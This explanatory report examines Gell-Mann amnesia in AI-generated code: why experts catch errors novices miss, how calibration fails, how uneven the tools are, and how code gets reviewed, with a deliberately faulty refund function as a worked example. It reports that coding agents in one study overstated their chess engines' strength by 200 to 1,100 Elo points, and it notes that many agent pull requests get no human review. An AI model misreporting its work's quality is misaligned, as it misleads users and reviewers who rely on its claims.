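# Gell-Mann amnesia and AI-generated code: why experts catch errors that novices miss

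## What Gell-Mann amnesia is and how it applies to code

Gell-Mann amnesia is the habit of trusting a source on unfamiliar subjects despite having caught its errors on a familiar one. The novelist Michael Crichton coined the name in 2002 to describe newspaper readers, and programmers have since applied it to AI coding tools. Some programmers find these tools unreliable for the kinds of code they know well but impressive for the kinds they don't. If the tools are about equally good at both, these programmers are missing errors in the unfamiliar code, which they are least able to check.

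### Crichton's newspaper reader

Crichton described the effect in "Why Speculate?", a talk he gave to the International Leadership Forum in La Jolla, California, on 26 April 2002. His main complaint was that the media had stopped reporting what had happened and started guessing what might happen next. He used the example of a newspaper reader to explain why audiences put up with this. The reader opens the paper to an article on a subject he knows well, such as physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton. The article is badly wrong, sometimes so wrong that it reverses cause and effect (Crichton called these the "wet streets cause rain" stories). The reader is amused or exasperated, but then he turns to the foreign news and reads about Palestine as if the rest of the paper were more accurate than the article he just read.

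Gell-Mann's part was small. Crichton said that the two of them had once discussed the effect, and that dropping a famous name made both himself and the effect sound more important. He offered no evidence for the effect, and had told his audience at the start that they would get "a series of bald assertions". The observation was also older than his talk. In January 1982 William French Smith, then US attorney general, quoted to the American Bar Association a saying of the magazine editor Erwin Knoll that everything in the newspapers is true except the rare story you happen to know at first hand.

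Crichton's version spread by repetition. Collins (2015) found it in a tweet and copied the passage into a blog post, *The Gell-Mann amnesia effect*. The philosopher Kilov (2021) quoted it in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, published in the journal *Synthese*, but added the proviso "If such an effect exists" and left the matter for others to investigate. That caution is right, because the name is a colloquial label and not an established finding of psychology. People also use it loosely. In the blog post *Let's talk about LLMs*, a programmer wishes for a portmanteau of "Gell-Mann amnesia" and "LLM" (large language model, the kind of AI system behind these tools). The word would describe people who expect LLMs to take over every job except their own, which is a belief more about employment than about errors.

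### The steps, for a newspaper and for a coding tool

The effect has three steps. The right-hand column below uses the example of an imaginary programmer at an insurance company who knows databases well but has never dealt with refund rules.

| Step | Newspaper reader | User of an AI coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Catches errors on a known subject | A physicist sees that an article on physics is wrong | The programmer asks for the total of all premiums and sees that the code counts a policy twice if it has had two claims |
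| Meets the same source on an unknown subject | The physicist turns to the foreign news | The programmer asks the same tool to calculate the refund on a cancelled policy |
| Fails to carry the lesson over | The physicist reads the foreign news as if it were accurate | The programmer accepts the refund code because it runs and the amounts look sensible |

Suppose the refund code returns the premium for every unused day, but the contracts let the company keep part of that money as a penalty. This is a plausible error, meaning a fault in code that runs and looks right. Someone who does not know the contracts cannot spot it from what is on the screen.

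One difference between a newspaper and an AI coding tool is that many journalists write a newspaper, so a bad article on physics is weak evidence about its foreign reporting. A single coding tool answers questions on every subject, so an error in one answer should count more against the next, though how much more is hard to say. Crichton thought the distrust should carry over almost entirely, and cited the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything). The essay *Gell-Mann checks* argues that you can judge a whole mind by one part only if it treats every part the same way. It describes agreeing with a philosophy teacher until the teacher talked nonsense about nuclear power, then wondering whether it was fair to reject the philosophy too. An AI tool may be much better at a popular programming language than at an insurer's refund rules, or the other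 way round. An error on one subject is therefore some reason to doubt the tool on others, but a user who trusts it on one subject and distrusts it on another isn't necessarily showing Gell-Mann amnesia.

Unlike an article about Palestine, code can also be tested by running it. A crash is a simple example of ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards, from a source other than the tool, whether the tool's output was correct. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of research on AI in programmers' editors, reports that "live" environments, which show what code does while the programmer is still looking at it, may help people judge code better by making it easier to check. But running the refund code just produces an amount, and only someone who knows what the refund should have been can tell whether that amount is right.

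Finally, a newspaper prints the same article for every reader, but a coding tool's output depends on what its user asks. A programmer who knows databases can mention in the prompt that a policy may have several claims, but would not know to mention the penalty when asking for code that handles refunds. The tool's work may therefore actually be worse on subjects its user does not know, regardless of how many errors the user notices.

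### How people get code from AI, and who reads it

People commonly get code from AI in three ways. In a chat, the user describes a task, receives a block of code and copies it where it is needed. With completion in an editor, the tool proposes the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts, changes or ignores them. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run programs and submit changes with little human direction. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which mostly helped during typing, from newer agents such as Claude Code, which can inspect a whole project, alter it and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for code review, in which reviewers read the change before the project accepts it.

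Someone who gets code from a chat or an editor is its first reader, and a private script may never have another. If an agent writes the code, the first person to read it closely may be the reviewer, if there is one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI systems were the only reviewers for 59% of those that were reviewed. The lack of review may have as much to do with the projects as with the agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, 71% of the agents' requests received some review, compared with 65% of the humans'.

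Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' accepted pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. But the reviewer was often the person who had started the agent. Nobody else examined 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of those that humans wrote. It is debatable whether that person counts as an independent reviewer, and in this study the choice alone determined whether agents' work got more or less independent review than human work. Someone who delegates an unfamiliar task to an agent and then reviews the result alone is in the same position as the physicist reading the foreign news.

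### Experts and novices

In this report, an expert is someone with the knowledge a given piece of code requires, and a novice is someone without it, regardless of job title or years of experience. The insurance programmer is therefore an expert on the premium total but a novice on the refund.

Programming expertise is knowledge of how code works, and it lets a reader spot the double counting. Domain expertise is knowledge of the field the code serves. A claims handler who has never programmed could tell from one worked example that the refund was too high, but could read the code for the premium total and see nothing wrong with it.

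Research on skill gives some reason to define expertise this narrowly. Kilov calls expertise "brittle" because proficiency in one area often fails to transfer even to areas that seem similar. Air-traffic controllers keep track of many things at once, but in a 1960 experiment they were no better than the general population at keeping track of shapes and colours. Skilled players of the video game Tetris were better than weaker players at mentally rotating Tetris pieces, but no better at rotating other shapes. Kilov suggests that Gell-Mann amnesia, if it is real, supplies two more examples: the reader who stops reading critically on the next page, and the journalist who writes outside his field. He concedes that some skills, including reading, do transfer. It is not obvious in advance whether skill at checking code transfers as reading does or stays as narrow as skill at Tetris. Somebody who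 programs well in one language can use at least part of that skill in the next.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a tool will be right. The programmer trusts the tool with premium totals if he expects the next one to be correct. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that trust in the same tool can differ from one task to another. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, as the programmer does when he installs the refund code in the company's system.

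Trusting code and accepting it often go together, and some research on coding tools has measured programmers' trust by the share of suggestions they accept. Baltes and colleagues object that people also accept code for other reasons, such as a deadline, and that many developers use AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy. This matters for Gell-Mann amnesia because a programmer who accepts unfamiliar code may believe it is correct, or may have no practical way to check it and hope it works.

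Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a tool and how often it is right. If nine in ten of the tool's premium totals are correct, a programmer who expects about nine in ten is well calibrated. Poor calibration can lead to two opposite mistakes:

- Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, as when the programmer installs the faulty refund code.
- Under-reliance is rejecting right output, as when the programmer throws away a correct premium total because the previous one was wrong.

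Rahman and colleagues describe the same two mistakes in code reviewers, who may approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny or reject useful work despite sufficient evidence. How much someone uses AI doesn't determine whether they make either mistake, because a heavy user can still check code carefully. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that most rejected deploying generated code without review, even though they increasingly turned to an LLM first when they needed information.

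Gell-Mann amnesia is a failure of calibration. A reader trusts a source more on some subjects than on others, which is reasonable if the source's accuracy also varies. But the reader's trust depends on how much they know about each subject rather than on how often the source is right about it.

### Two claims in one story

Crichton's story contains two claims that need separate tests. The detection claim is that experts notice more errors than novices in the same output. The forgetting claim is that people who have caught errors in their own field stop taking those errors into account when they read about other subjects.

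A researcher can test the detection claim by giving the same faulty code to people with and without the relevant knowledge and comparing their hit rates, meaning the share of real errors each person notices. The researcher also has to count false alarms, where someone rejects correct code as wrong, because a person who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate even if they understand none of the code. To test the forgetting claim, the researcher has to measure how much people trust a tool on an unfamiliar subject, let some of them catch it making errors on a familiar one, and see whether their trust on the unfamiliar subject falls.

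Either claim could be true without the other. The insurance programmer might be unable to see the fault in the refund code but remember the double counting, and so send the code to a claims handler. One participant in the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) had a similar attitude, and would "never trust ChatGPT" on important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about. A beginner who has never caught an error has no error to forget, so if beginners admire a tool that experts complain about, the detection claim is enough to explain it.

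Uncritical acceptance outside one's field does not prove that a person has forgotten earlier errors either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes from earlier experiments that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check, and checking usually takes more effort on an unfamiliar subject. The programmer may remember the double counting and still decide not to spend an afternoon on the refund rules.

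The limited evidence from outside programming does not favour the idea that people forget errors entirely. In the experiments on news sources in *Is trust a zero-sum game*, people trusted a source less if it had made an error. The average rating for a politically neutral source was 2.36 after an error and 3.95 without one; for a mainstream source the drop was smaller, from 5.10 to 4.71. But these ratings were of a source in general, so they cannot show whether people who notice an error on one subject still trust the source on the next, as Crichton described. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 31% of participants reported that false statements by LLMs had significantly reduced their trust, 20% reported a minor loss, and 49% reported no change. Unchanged trust could mean that people forgot the errors, or that they had already allowed for them.

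## What programmers report, and what else could explain it

Several programmers have described something like Gell-Mann amnesia in their use of AI coding tools. They disagree about the cause, and one well-known expert now reports the opposite experience in his own speciality. At least five explanations fit these accounts, and only some involve forgetting.

### Four accounts

The web developer Chris Coyier compared AI to a television quiz in *The Jeopardy Phenomenon*, a blog post of December 2025. A *Jeopardy* question seems hard if you know nothing about the subject, but absurdly basic if it is about your own hobby. Coyier thinks AI-generated code similarly seems fine outside your expertise, especially if it works the first time, but if you know the technology or the surrounding code well, there is a good chance you will find something "not quite right". Unlike the newspaper stories Crichton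 described, the quiz questions are shallow but correct, so an expert's disappointment with AI may not always be about errors.

The essay *LLM Shibboleths determine AI effectiveness* (2025) describes how its writer, while building an AI tutoring app, asked it to explain the Carnot cycle, an idealised heat engine in physics that the writer only vaguely understood. The writer found the explanation very impressive, but later tried Olympiad mathematics problems, a long-standing speciality, and got "absolute nonsense". The complaint about Olympiad problems is now well out of date. The comparison was also uneven, because explaining a textbook topic is easier than solving a competition problem, so the AI may really have been better at the physics task.

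The same writer's experience with code was partly the opposite. The writer was an experienced back-end engineer (someone who works on servers and databases) and got good results from Cursor, an AI code editor, in that area. The writer was a novice at front-end code, which runs in the user's browser, and got bad results there, but understood how buggy they were only after learning more and having to fix them.

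The essay attributes the difference in quality to vocabulary. An expert asks for a "soft delete" and a "deleted_at" field, while a novice can only describe what should happen on the screen. The expert's terms steer the model towards the kind of code experienced engineers write.

In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett jokes about people who expect AI to take every job except their own. He has spent much of his career building database-backed web applications, and he sees little gain from LLMs there. He supposes that generating the skeleton of such an application looks impressive to outsiders, but the web framework Rails could do it twenty years ago. His complaint is about novelty, and he doesn't say that the skeleton contains errors. He says he spends most of his time finding out what people need, specifying it and testing prototypes. An outsider who sees only the code could easily mistake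 it for the whole job, which may be why people think other people's jobs are easier to automate than their own.

*On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, a post from the summer of 2026 by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes a senior engineer who changed his mind about Claude Code. In January the engineer had told Newport that it cut a week's work to two days. He later wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code had looked reasonable but contained "hard-to-spot bugs", and he had found it easy to skip careful review when everyone was trying to work faster. Despite his experience, he had been impressed by faulty code in his own profession. A commenter who works on reinsurance software reported that the AI's largest change worked for one case and broke all the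 others, which the commenter saw only after taking the time to understand the logic.

### An expert impressed in his own field

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, reported the usual pattern in January 2024. He found LLMs useful for Python and for libraries he had not studied, but they almost always failed at his speciality, system programming in C. He tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by asking for a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set. A good one needs several hash functions (functions that turn text into numbers) with unrelated results, but GPT-4 wrote two very similar ones. It produced a better design when he told it exactly what was wrong, which a novice would not have known to do.

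Two years later, antirez called system programming "particularly apt" for AI. In January 2026 he reported that Claude Code had fixed intermittent failures in Redis's tests and written a 700-line C library in five minutes. He also gave it the design document for changes he had already made to part of Redis, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes. This is stronger evidence than a general impression because he could compare its code with his own.

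By July 2026, antirez considered his own reviews of AI code for Redis "mostly pointless". He kept doing them out of respect for Redis's users, but expected the newest models to find far more errors than he would. He disliked how some of the code was written, but called this a matter of taste and said colleagues had written much worse by hand.

Sanfilippo was an expert in C throughout, so the change must have come largely from the tools or from how he used them. His low opinion of AI-written C in 2024 was probably an accurate judgement of GPT-4, and his higher opinion of its Python may not have been Gell-Mann amnesia. The tools have changed quickly for others too. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer estimates that AI agents helped with 20% of his coding effort one August and about 60% within a year. Complaints from 2024 or 2025 are therefore weak evidence about current tools, although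 the reasons people gave for them may still apply.

### What such accounts can show

The accounts show that the experience is real and familiar to people who write about programming. Coyier made up his own name for it, which suggests he was not just repeating Crichton. Others already knew about Gell-Mann amnesia, which may have influenced what they noticed.

The accounts can't show how common the experience is, because someone who finds AI equally good or equally bad at everything has less reason to write a post about it. Estimating that would take a representative survey.

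These reports are also weak evidence about the cause, because people cannot report errors they did not notice. The front-end novice and the reinsurance programmer could report errors only because they later learned enough to notice them. People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. Bennett cites an early-2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

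### Five explanations and what each predicts

A programmer may criticise a tool's work on familiar code but praise its work on unfamiliar code. The table lists five possible reasons for this difference and a way to test each one.

| Explanation | What is happening | What we should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The programmer catches errors in familiar code but stops taking them into account elsewhere | A reminder of those errors lowers the programmer's trust in the unfamiliar code |
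| Unseen errors | Both kinds of code contain equally many errors, but the programmer notices fewer in the unfamiliar code | An expert finds just as many errors in the code that the programmer praised |
| Uneven tools | The tool is better at common or beginners' tasks, which people tend to request outside their own field | Independent tests find fewer errors in the unfamiliar code |
| Higher standards or a personal stake | Experts want more than working code, or want their own skills to remain valuable | Experts reject code that passes its tests; if they have a stake, they object less when they think a person wrote it |
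| A worse alternative | The tool helps most where the programmer could do least without it | The programmer still values the unfamiliar code after learning about its faults |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Unseen errors alone could produce a large gap, since a programmer who notices nine errors in ten will think much less of a tool than one who notices one in ten. Researchers can test the tools directly to check whether they perform unevenly, without experiments on people.

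### How uneven the tools are

AI tools are now very good at fixing ordinary bugs in popular Python projects. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which ranks models on 500 such tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% as of 1 September 2026. The models were trained on a lot of similar code, so these scores may not carry over to less common work.

**Programming languages.** Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated 227 hard problems into nine languages, so differences in the problems could not explain differences in the scores. Four models solved 59–89% of the problems in Python and Java, depending on the model and language. They solved 27–84% in less common languages such as Lua and Racket, but only 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models' training data included almost no code in them.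 The models, which included the now-old GPT-4o and o3-mini, had no examples or documentation for the languages.

Newer agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents short problems in four deliberately strange languages. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. All six had scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so this difference would have been hard to predict from their results on popular Python projects.

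The best agents often relied on their skill in Python, writing Python programs that generated code in the rare language instead of writing it directly. When the researchers banned this in Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

Agent-written code also costs more in rare languages. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had agents write chess engines in 17 languages, including COBOL and the typesetting language LaTeX. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language. An engine in a mainstream language typically took a handful of prompts and $2–30, compared with 25–50 prompts and $60–480 in the harder ones. The strongest engines were all written in mainstream compiled languages, though the study could not separate the agents' skill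 from other causes, such as the speed of the language.

The agents also overestimated their engines' playing strength by 200 to 1,100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A 200-point error can make the weaker player look like the favourite. Someone who knew little about chess and believed the agent's figure would have been badly misled, even though the engine worked.

Popularity doesn't explain all the differences between languages. One agent in *SWE-Trail* (2026) solved 75% of its tasks in Rust, 71% in JavaScript and 69% in C, but 37% in Go, which is also widely used. Each language had only 12 to 44 tasks, and the tasks differed between languages, so the Go ones may have been harder.

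A library is ready-made code that other programs use. Research summarised in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) found that models do better when a task needs only Python's built-in library than when it needs outside ones, and that they often write code for versions of a library that no longer exist. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) explains that private libraries are even harder because models usually weren't trained on them and there are few public examples.

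This matters for Gell-Mann amnesia because programmers often know their company's private code best. When they try a new field, they are more likely to start a small project with popular public libraries. They could then correctly report that the tool was worse at their own work than in the new field.

How well AI agents write code now seems to depend heavily on the size of the task. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 major changes to software systems averaging 2.4 million lines of code. Each task began with a design proposal, as such changes often do in practice. The best agents, which used Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks, although the same model had scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified.

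Agents often failed because they did not find all the code they needed to change. When the researchers gave three agents a list of the relevant files and details of the interfaces, their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, though none exceeded 34%. People who know a system well already have much of this information, so they can more easily notice when an agent has missed something. The difficulty of finding the relevant code may also explain why Newport's readers disagreed. Several who were happy with AI were building new projects, while the reinsurance programmer was changing a large and messy old one.

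Models can also be weak in specialised knowledge. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026) had programmers write 300 tasks about problems specific to non-English software, such as text encoding and cultural conventions. The best of six leading models passed 63.1%, and the models ranked differently than they did on general coding tests. An English-speaking programmer might never notice the models' errors on such tasks.

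The evidence therefore suggests that part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code arises because AI tools handle some kinds of code better than others. This doesn't mean AI is always better at whatever the user doesn't know. Front-end code is very common, yet the *Shibboleths* writer got buggy front-end code and didn't see at first how bad it was. A novice may also be working in a rare language or on a large old system, where the tool is weak and the novice doesn't know enough to notice.

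### Higher standards and worse alternatives

Experts may also be judging qualities that novices do not look for. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents realistic tasks from open-source projects and scores their solutions in two ways. The basic score requires the code to work. The "tasteful" score also requires it to avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 had a basic score of 61.8% and a tasteful score of 39.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions failed the stricter standard.

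A novice who runs one of those solutions sees a program that works, but an expert may see code that will be awkward to maintain. They can disagree about its quality even if neither missed a functional error. The scores are only a rough guide to what experts would say because two AI models judge the quality, although Snorkel AI checked their standards against human reviewers.

The same benchmark shows how hard it is to predict where a model will succeed. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reported that three leading models each produced tasteful solutions to 33 tasks, but that only 13 tasks were common to all three. A user who learns where one model is reliable may have to relearn this after switching to another.

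Higher standards can affect writing as well as code. In *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, King (2025) writes that he always has to correct nuances in AI drafts about his profession, programme evaluation, and put the drafts into his own voice. But he accepted an AI's choice of flour for fish batter without checking it, and the batter turned out crispy but a little bland. Some of his corrections were matters of style, and he had no comparable preferences about flour.

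It is harder to tell whether experts criticise AI because they want their own skills to remain valuable. Sanfilippo asks whether much of the resistance to AI coding is "ideological", but a blog post is poor evidence of its author's motives. Bennett argues that coding takes up only a small part of his time, and his hopes for his profession don't affect whether that is true. Researchers could test for bias by showing experts the same code and telling only some of them that an AI wrote it.

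Finally, a tool can be more useful in an unfamiliar field even if its code is no better there. In his 2024 post, Sanfilippo described using ChatGPT to help write a Bluetooth program in Objective-C, a language he had not used for ten years. He called the result "not exactly beautiful", but said that without the tool he "wouldn't even have tried".

One of Newport's commenters, who designs software but does not code, was similarly delighted with a timer app and a sound controller built with AI. The commenter had wanted software like this for years, and none of it was critical to a business. Being pleased with such an app is reasonable even if a professional would find many faults in it, as long as nobody relies on it where those faults would do serious harm.

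## Why the same error is visible to one reader and hidden from another

People notice an error when something in the code clashes with something they already know. If it clashes with nothing they know, it looks correct to them however carefully they read. Take a yearly insurance policy with no penalty for cancelling, so that the customer gets back the premium for every unused day. An AI tool writes this Python function to calculate the refund:

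```
def refund(premium, start, cancelled):
    # Cover ends at the start of the cancellation date.
    days_used = (cancelled - start).days + 1
    return premuim * (365 - days_used) / 365
```

A customer pays 1,200 for a policy that starts on 1 January 2028 and cancels it on 10 April, after 100 days. Because 2028 is a leap year, 266 of the policy's 366 days are unused, and the correct refund is 1,200 × 266 ÷ 366 = 872.13. The function has three faults.

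| Fault | Refund if this is the only fault | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| "premuim" is a misspelling | None, because the function crashes | Anyone who runs it |
| "+ 1" counts the cancellation date as a day of cover | 868.85 | A programmer, who knows that subtracting the dates already gives 100 |
| 365 is fixed, but the contract counts the actual days in the year | 871.23 | An insurance specialist |

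The fixed 365 is the hardest error to catch by running the function. The customer loses only 0.90, and the refund is correct for any policy that doesn't include a 29 February. A programmer could test the function on hundreds of ordinary policies without seeing anything wrong.

The two kinds of expertise overlap somewhat. Zietsman (2026) planted the same fault in a small experiment, and an AI reviewer caught it every time, apparently because a fixed 365 is a common warning sign in code. A programmer might suspect it for the same reason. But some financial contracts do divide by 365 every year, so only someone who knows this contract can say whether the 365 is wrong.

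### How experienced programmers read code

Experienced programmers take in a program in groups of lines. In a 1976 experiment by Shneiderman, people memorised one program in its proper order and another with its lines shuffled. The experienced programmers combined several lines into one unit and remembered what the unit did, according to the *Extended Online Appendix* to a review of research on how people understand programs.

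In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know "plans", which are standard fragments of code for common jobs, and "rules of discourse", which are conventions for putting them together, such as giving a variable a name that matches its purpose. They tested this by removing a line from each of several programs and asking people to supply it, and the results supported their proposal.

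Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, ran a similar test with 45 programmers. A third were novices with about two months of Pascal, a third had finished a nine-month course, and a third were teachers or professionals who had used it regularly for over two years. Each program had a gap and three fragments that might fill it. One program calculated square roots, so it needed a guard, a line that catches negative numbers before they cause an error. One of the wrong fragments had the check backwards and turned positive numbers negative.

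The professionals and the people who had finished the course mostly chose the fragments that fitted the standard plan. The novices chose fragments that broke the plan about as often as ones that fitted it. The professionals also made the most use of conventions. For example, they were more likely than either other group to avoid a fragment that stored a minimum in a variable called "Max". The exercises were short and showed the alternatives side by side, which makes comparison easier than it is in a real review.

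Stored plans also help people notice what is missing, because readers notice a gap only if they expect something to fill it. *A Comparison of Novice Coders' Approaches to Reading Code* describes experts in another field who found the empty space in a picture more informative than the ball drawn in it. Someone who has worked out many refunds by hand expects a step that finds the length of the policy year. The function has no such step, and its absence may be as obvious to that person as the misspelling, while a programmer who doesn't expect the step thinks the function is complete.

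This is why programming expertise alone may not be enough. Détienne concluded in 1988 that understanding a program takes knowledge of both the code and the field it serves. Another experiment that year, also summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, found that experts who didn't know a programming language well made up for it with their knowledge of the field. Years of practice don't reliably substitute for specific knowledge either. When Davies compared programmers of similar experience, those who had also worked on program design made better use of highlighted plans to find faults in them.

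Eye-tracking studies support part of this account. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reports a consistent finding that novices tend to read code in order, while experts jump around, following the program's logic and their own guesses about it. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important parts of a program, whereas novices made little distinction between parts.

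The evidence on how long people look is less consistent. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes an experiment with 207 people in which novices paused in more places and looked for longer. Other studies found that experts paused more, and some found different eye movements without any difference in accuracy. Eye movements are therefore only indirect evidence of what someone will notice.

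Experts can miss errors too. Programmers avoid working through every line by looking for "beacons", familiar features that suggest what a piece of code does. For example, a line that finds the middle of a list suggests a standard way of searching it. When Wiedenbeck showed people programs with false beacons in 1991, the beacons tended to mislead them about what the programs did. Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did. An expert in a hurry can recognise the outline of a refund calculation without checking the number it divides by.

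### Why tidy code hides errors

People who write code carelessly often leave signs of it, such as inconsistent names or half-finished comments. A reviewer who doesn't understand what the code calculates can still use these signs to decide where to look more closely.

Suppose 20% of the functions people write are faulty, and half of the faulty functions but only a tenth of the correct ones are untidy. An untidy function then has a 56% chance of being faulty, and a tidy one has a 12% chance. If an AI tool makes mistakes at the same rate but writes everything equally tidily, every function has a 20% chance of being faulty, and tidiness no longer helps a reviewer tell which ones are more likely to be faulty.

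Spinellis (2026) makes a related argument in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. People make mistakes for many reasons, including lapses of attention and overconfidence, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. But an LLM builds its answer from probable next pieces of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. The fixed 365 fits this argument because it is probably the most common number in code about years, so a model is likely to write it and a person can easily overlook it.

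Chacón Sartori (2025) draws a similar contrast in *Architectures of Error* between human errors, which come from misunderstanding or inattention, and AI errors, which come from statistical patterns in the training data. Both contrasts are arguments rather than findings from experiments on reviewers. Training models on people's approval may also make wrong answers more convincing.

Novices probably lose more than experts when code is uniformly tidy. In a 1987 experiment by Boehm-Davis, Holt and Schultz, a program's surface structure affected novices' understanding but not experts'. An insurance specialist who knows that the contract counts actual days can become suspicious of 365 even when the comments are tidy.

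Spinellis also points out that writing code by hand tests a programmer's understanding. Programmers who don't understand a system usually can't make a working change to it. With an AI tool, they can get a change that passes every automatic test without having to find out whether they understand the system. Someone writing the refund function by hand would at least have to choose a number to divide by, and might stop to ask an insurance specialist, though many programmers would just type 365.

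### How missed errors improve a tool's reputation

Suppose an AI tool produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and two people check them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that neither rejects any correct output.

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reader rejects only the errors they find. A reader with a hit rate of 80% finds 16 errors and accepts the other 84 outputs, of which 4 are wrong, or 4.8%. A reader with a hit rate of 20% finds 4 errors and accepts 96 outputs, of which 16 are wrong, or 16.7%. In general, if a share *e* of the outputs is wrong and the hit rate is *H*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is *e*(1 − *H*) ÷ (1 − *eH*).

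The tool is right 80% of the time, but the person who noticed only 4 errors will think it is right 96% of the time, and the one who noticed 16 will put it at 84%. So the person with the higher opinion of the tool ends up with more than three times the proportion of faulty code.

The same difference can also occur within one person. If the insurance programmer catches 80% of the errors in database code, his speciality, and 20% of those in refund rules, a tool that is equally unreliable at both will seem to him four times as error-prone in database code.

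He could correct for the difference if he knew his hit rates. Four visible errors at a hit rate of 20% imply 20 errors in total (4 ÷ 0.2). The same four would imply 5 in total at a hit rate of 80%, or 40 at 10%. He can't tell these cases apart by rereading the code, because he can't see the errors he needs to count. He needs ground-truth feedback, such as an insurance specialist's review of a sample. Customer complaints are unlikely to provide it when a refund is only 0.90 too low.

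### Do novices overestimate themselves?

A popular theory holds that novices overestimate how often they catch errors. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that people with little skill overestimate their ability because judging a performance takes the same skill as producing one. He concludes that junior programmers are at greater risk of accepting faulty AI code.

The usual evidence for the effect comes from studies that give people a test, ask how well they think they did compared with others, and divide them into four groups by score. People in the lowest group greatly overestimate their rank, while those in the highest underestimate theirs somewhat.

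Critics object that this pattern can appear even if novices are no worse than experts at judging themselves. Suppose everyone, regardless of skill, makes the same uninformed guess that they did better than 60% of the others. People in the bottom quarter beat 12.5% of the others on average, so they overestimate by 47.5 percentage points. People in the top quarter beat 87.5% on average, so they underestimate by 27.5 points. A graph of these results would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect.

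Luck exaggerates the pattern because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day, so even an accurate estimate of their usual ability looks like overconfidence. It is better to group people by one test and compare their estimates with their results on another. Researchers can then check whether novices' estimates follow their real scores less closely than experts' do.

Whoever is right about this, even a modest novice can't count the errors they didn't notice, so they may not know whether they caught most of them or hardly any. Experts may have a similar problem outside their field. Spinellis also cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", from a study in which people thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. He suggests that people may similarly overestimate their understanding of code.

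### Why suspicion is not enough

A novice who learns all this might reject more of the tool's work. They would then catch more errors, but also raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory distinguishes people's sensitivity, or how well they can detect errors, from their tendency to report one. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this distinction to people who check AI output.

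The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime, written *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A *d′* of 0 means the checker rejects correct and incorrect outputs equally often, which is no better than chance.

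The table uses the same 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, but now allows for false alarms.

| Checker | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | *d′* | Wrong outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2.49 | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| Novice | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.80 | 16 of 92 (17.4%) |
| The same novice, more suspicious | 16 of 20 | About 41 of 80 | 0.80 | 4 of 43 (9.3%) |
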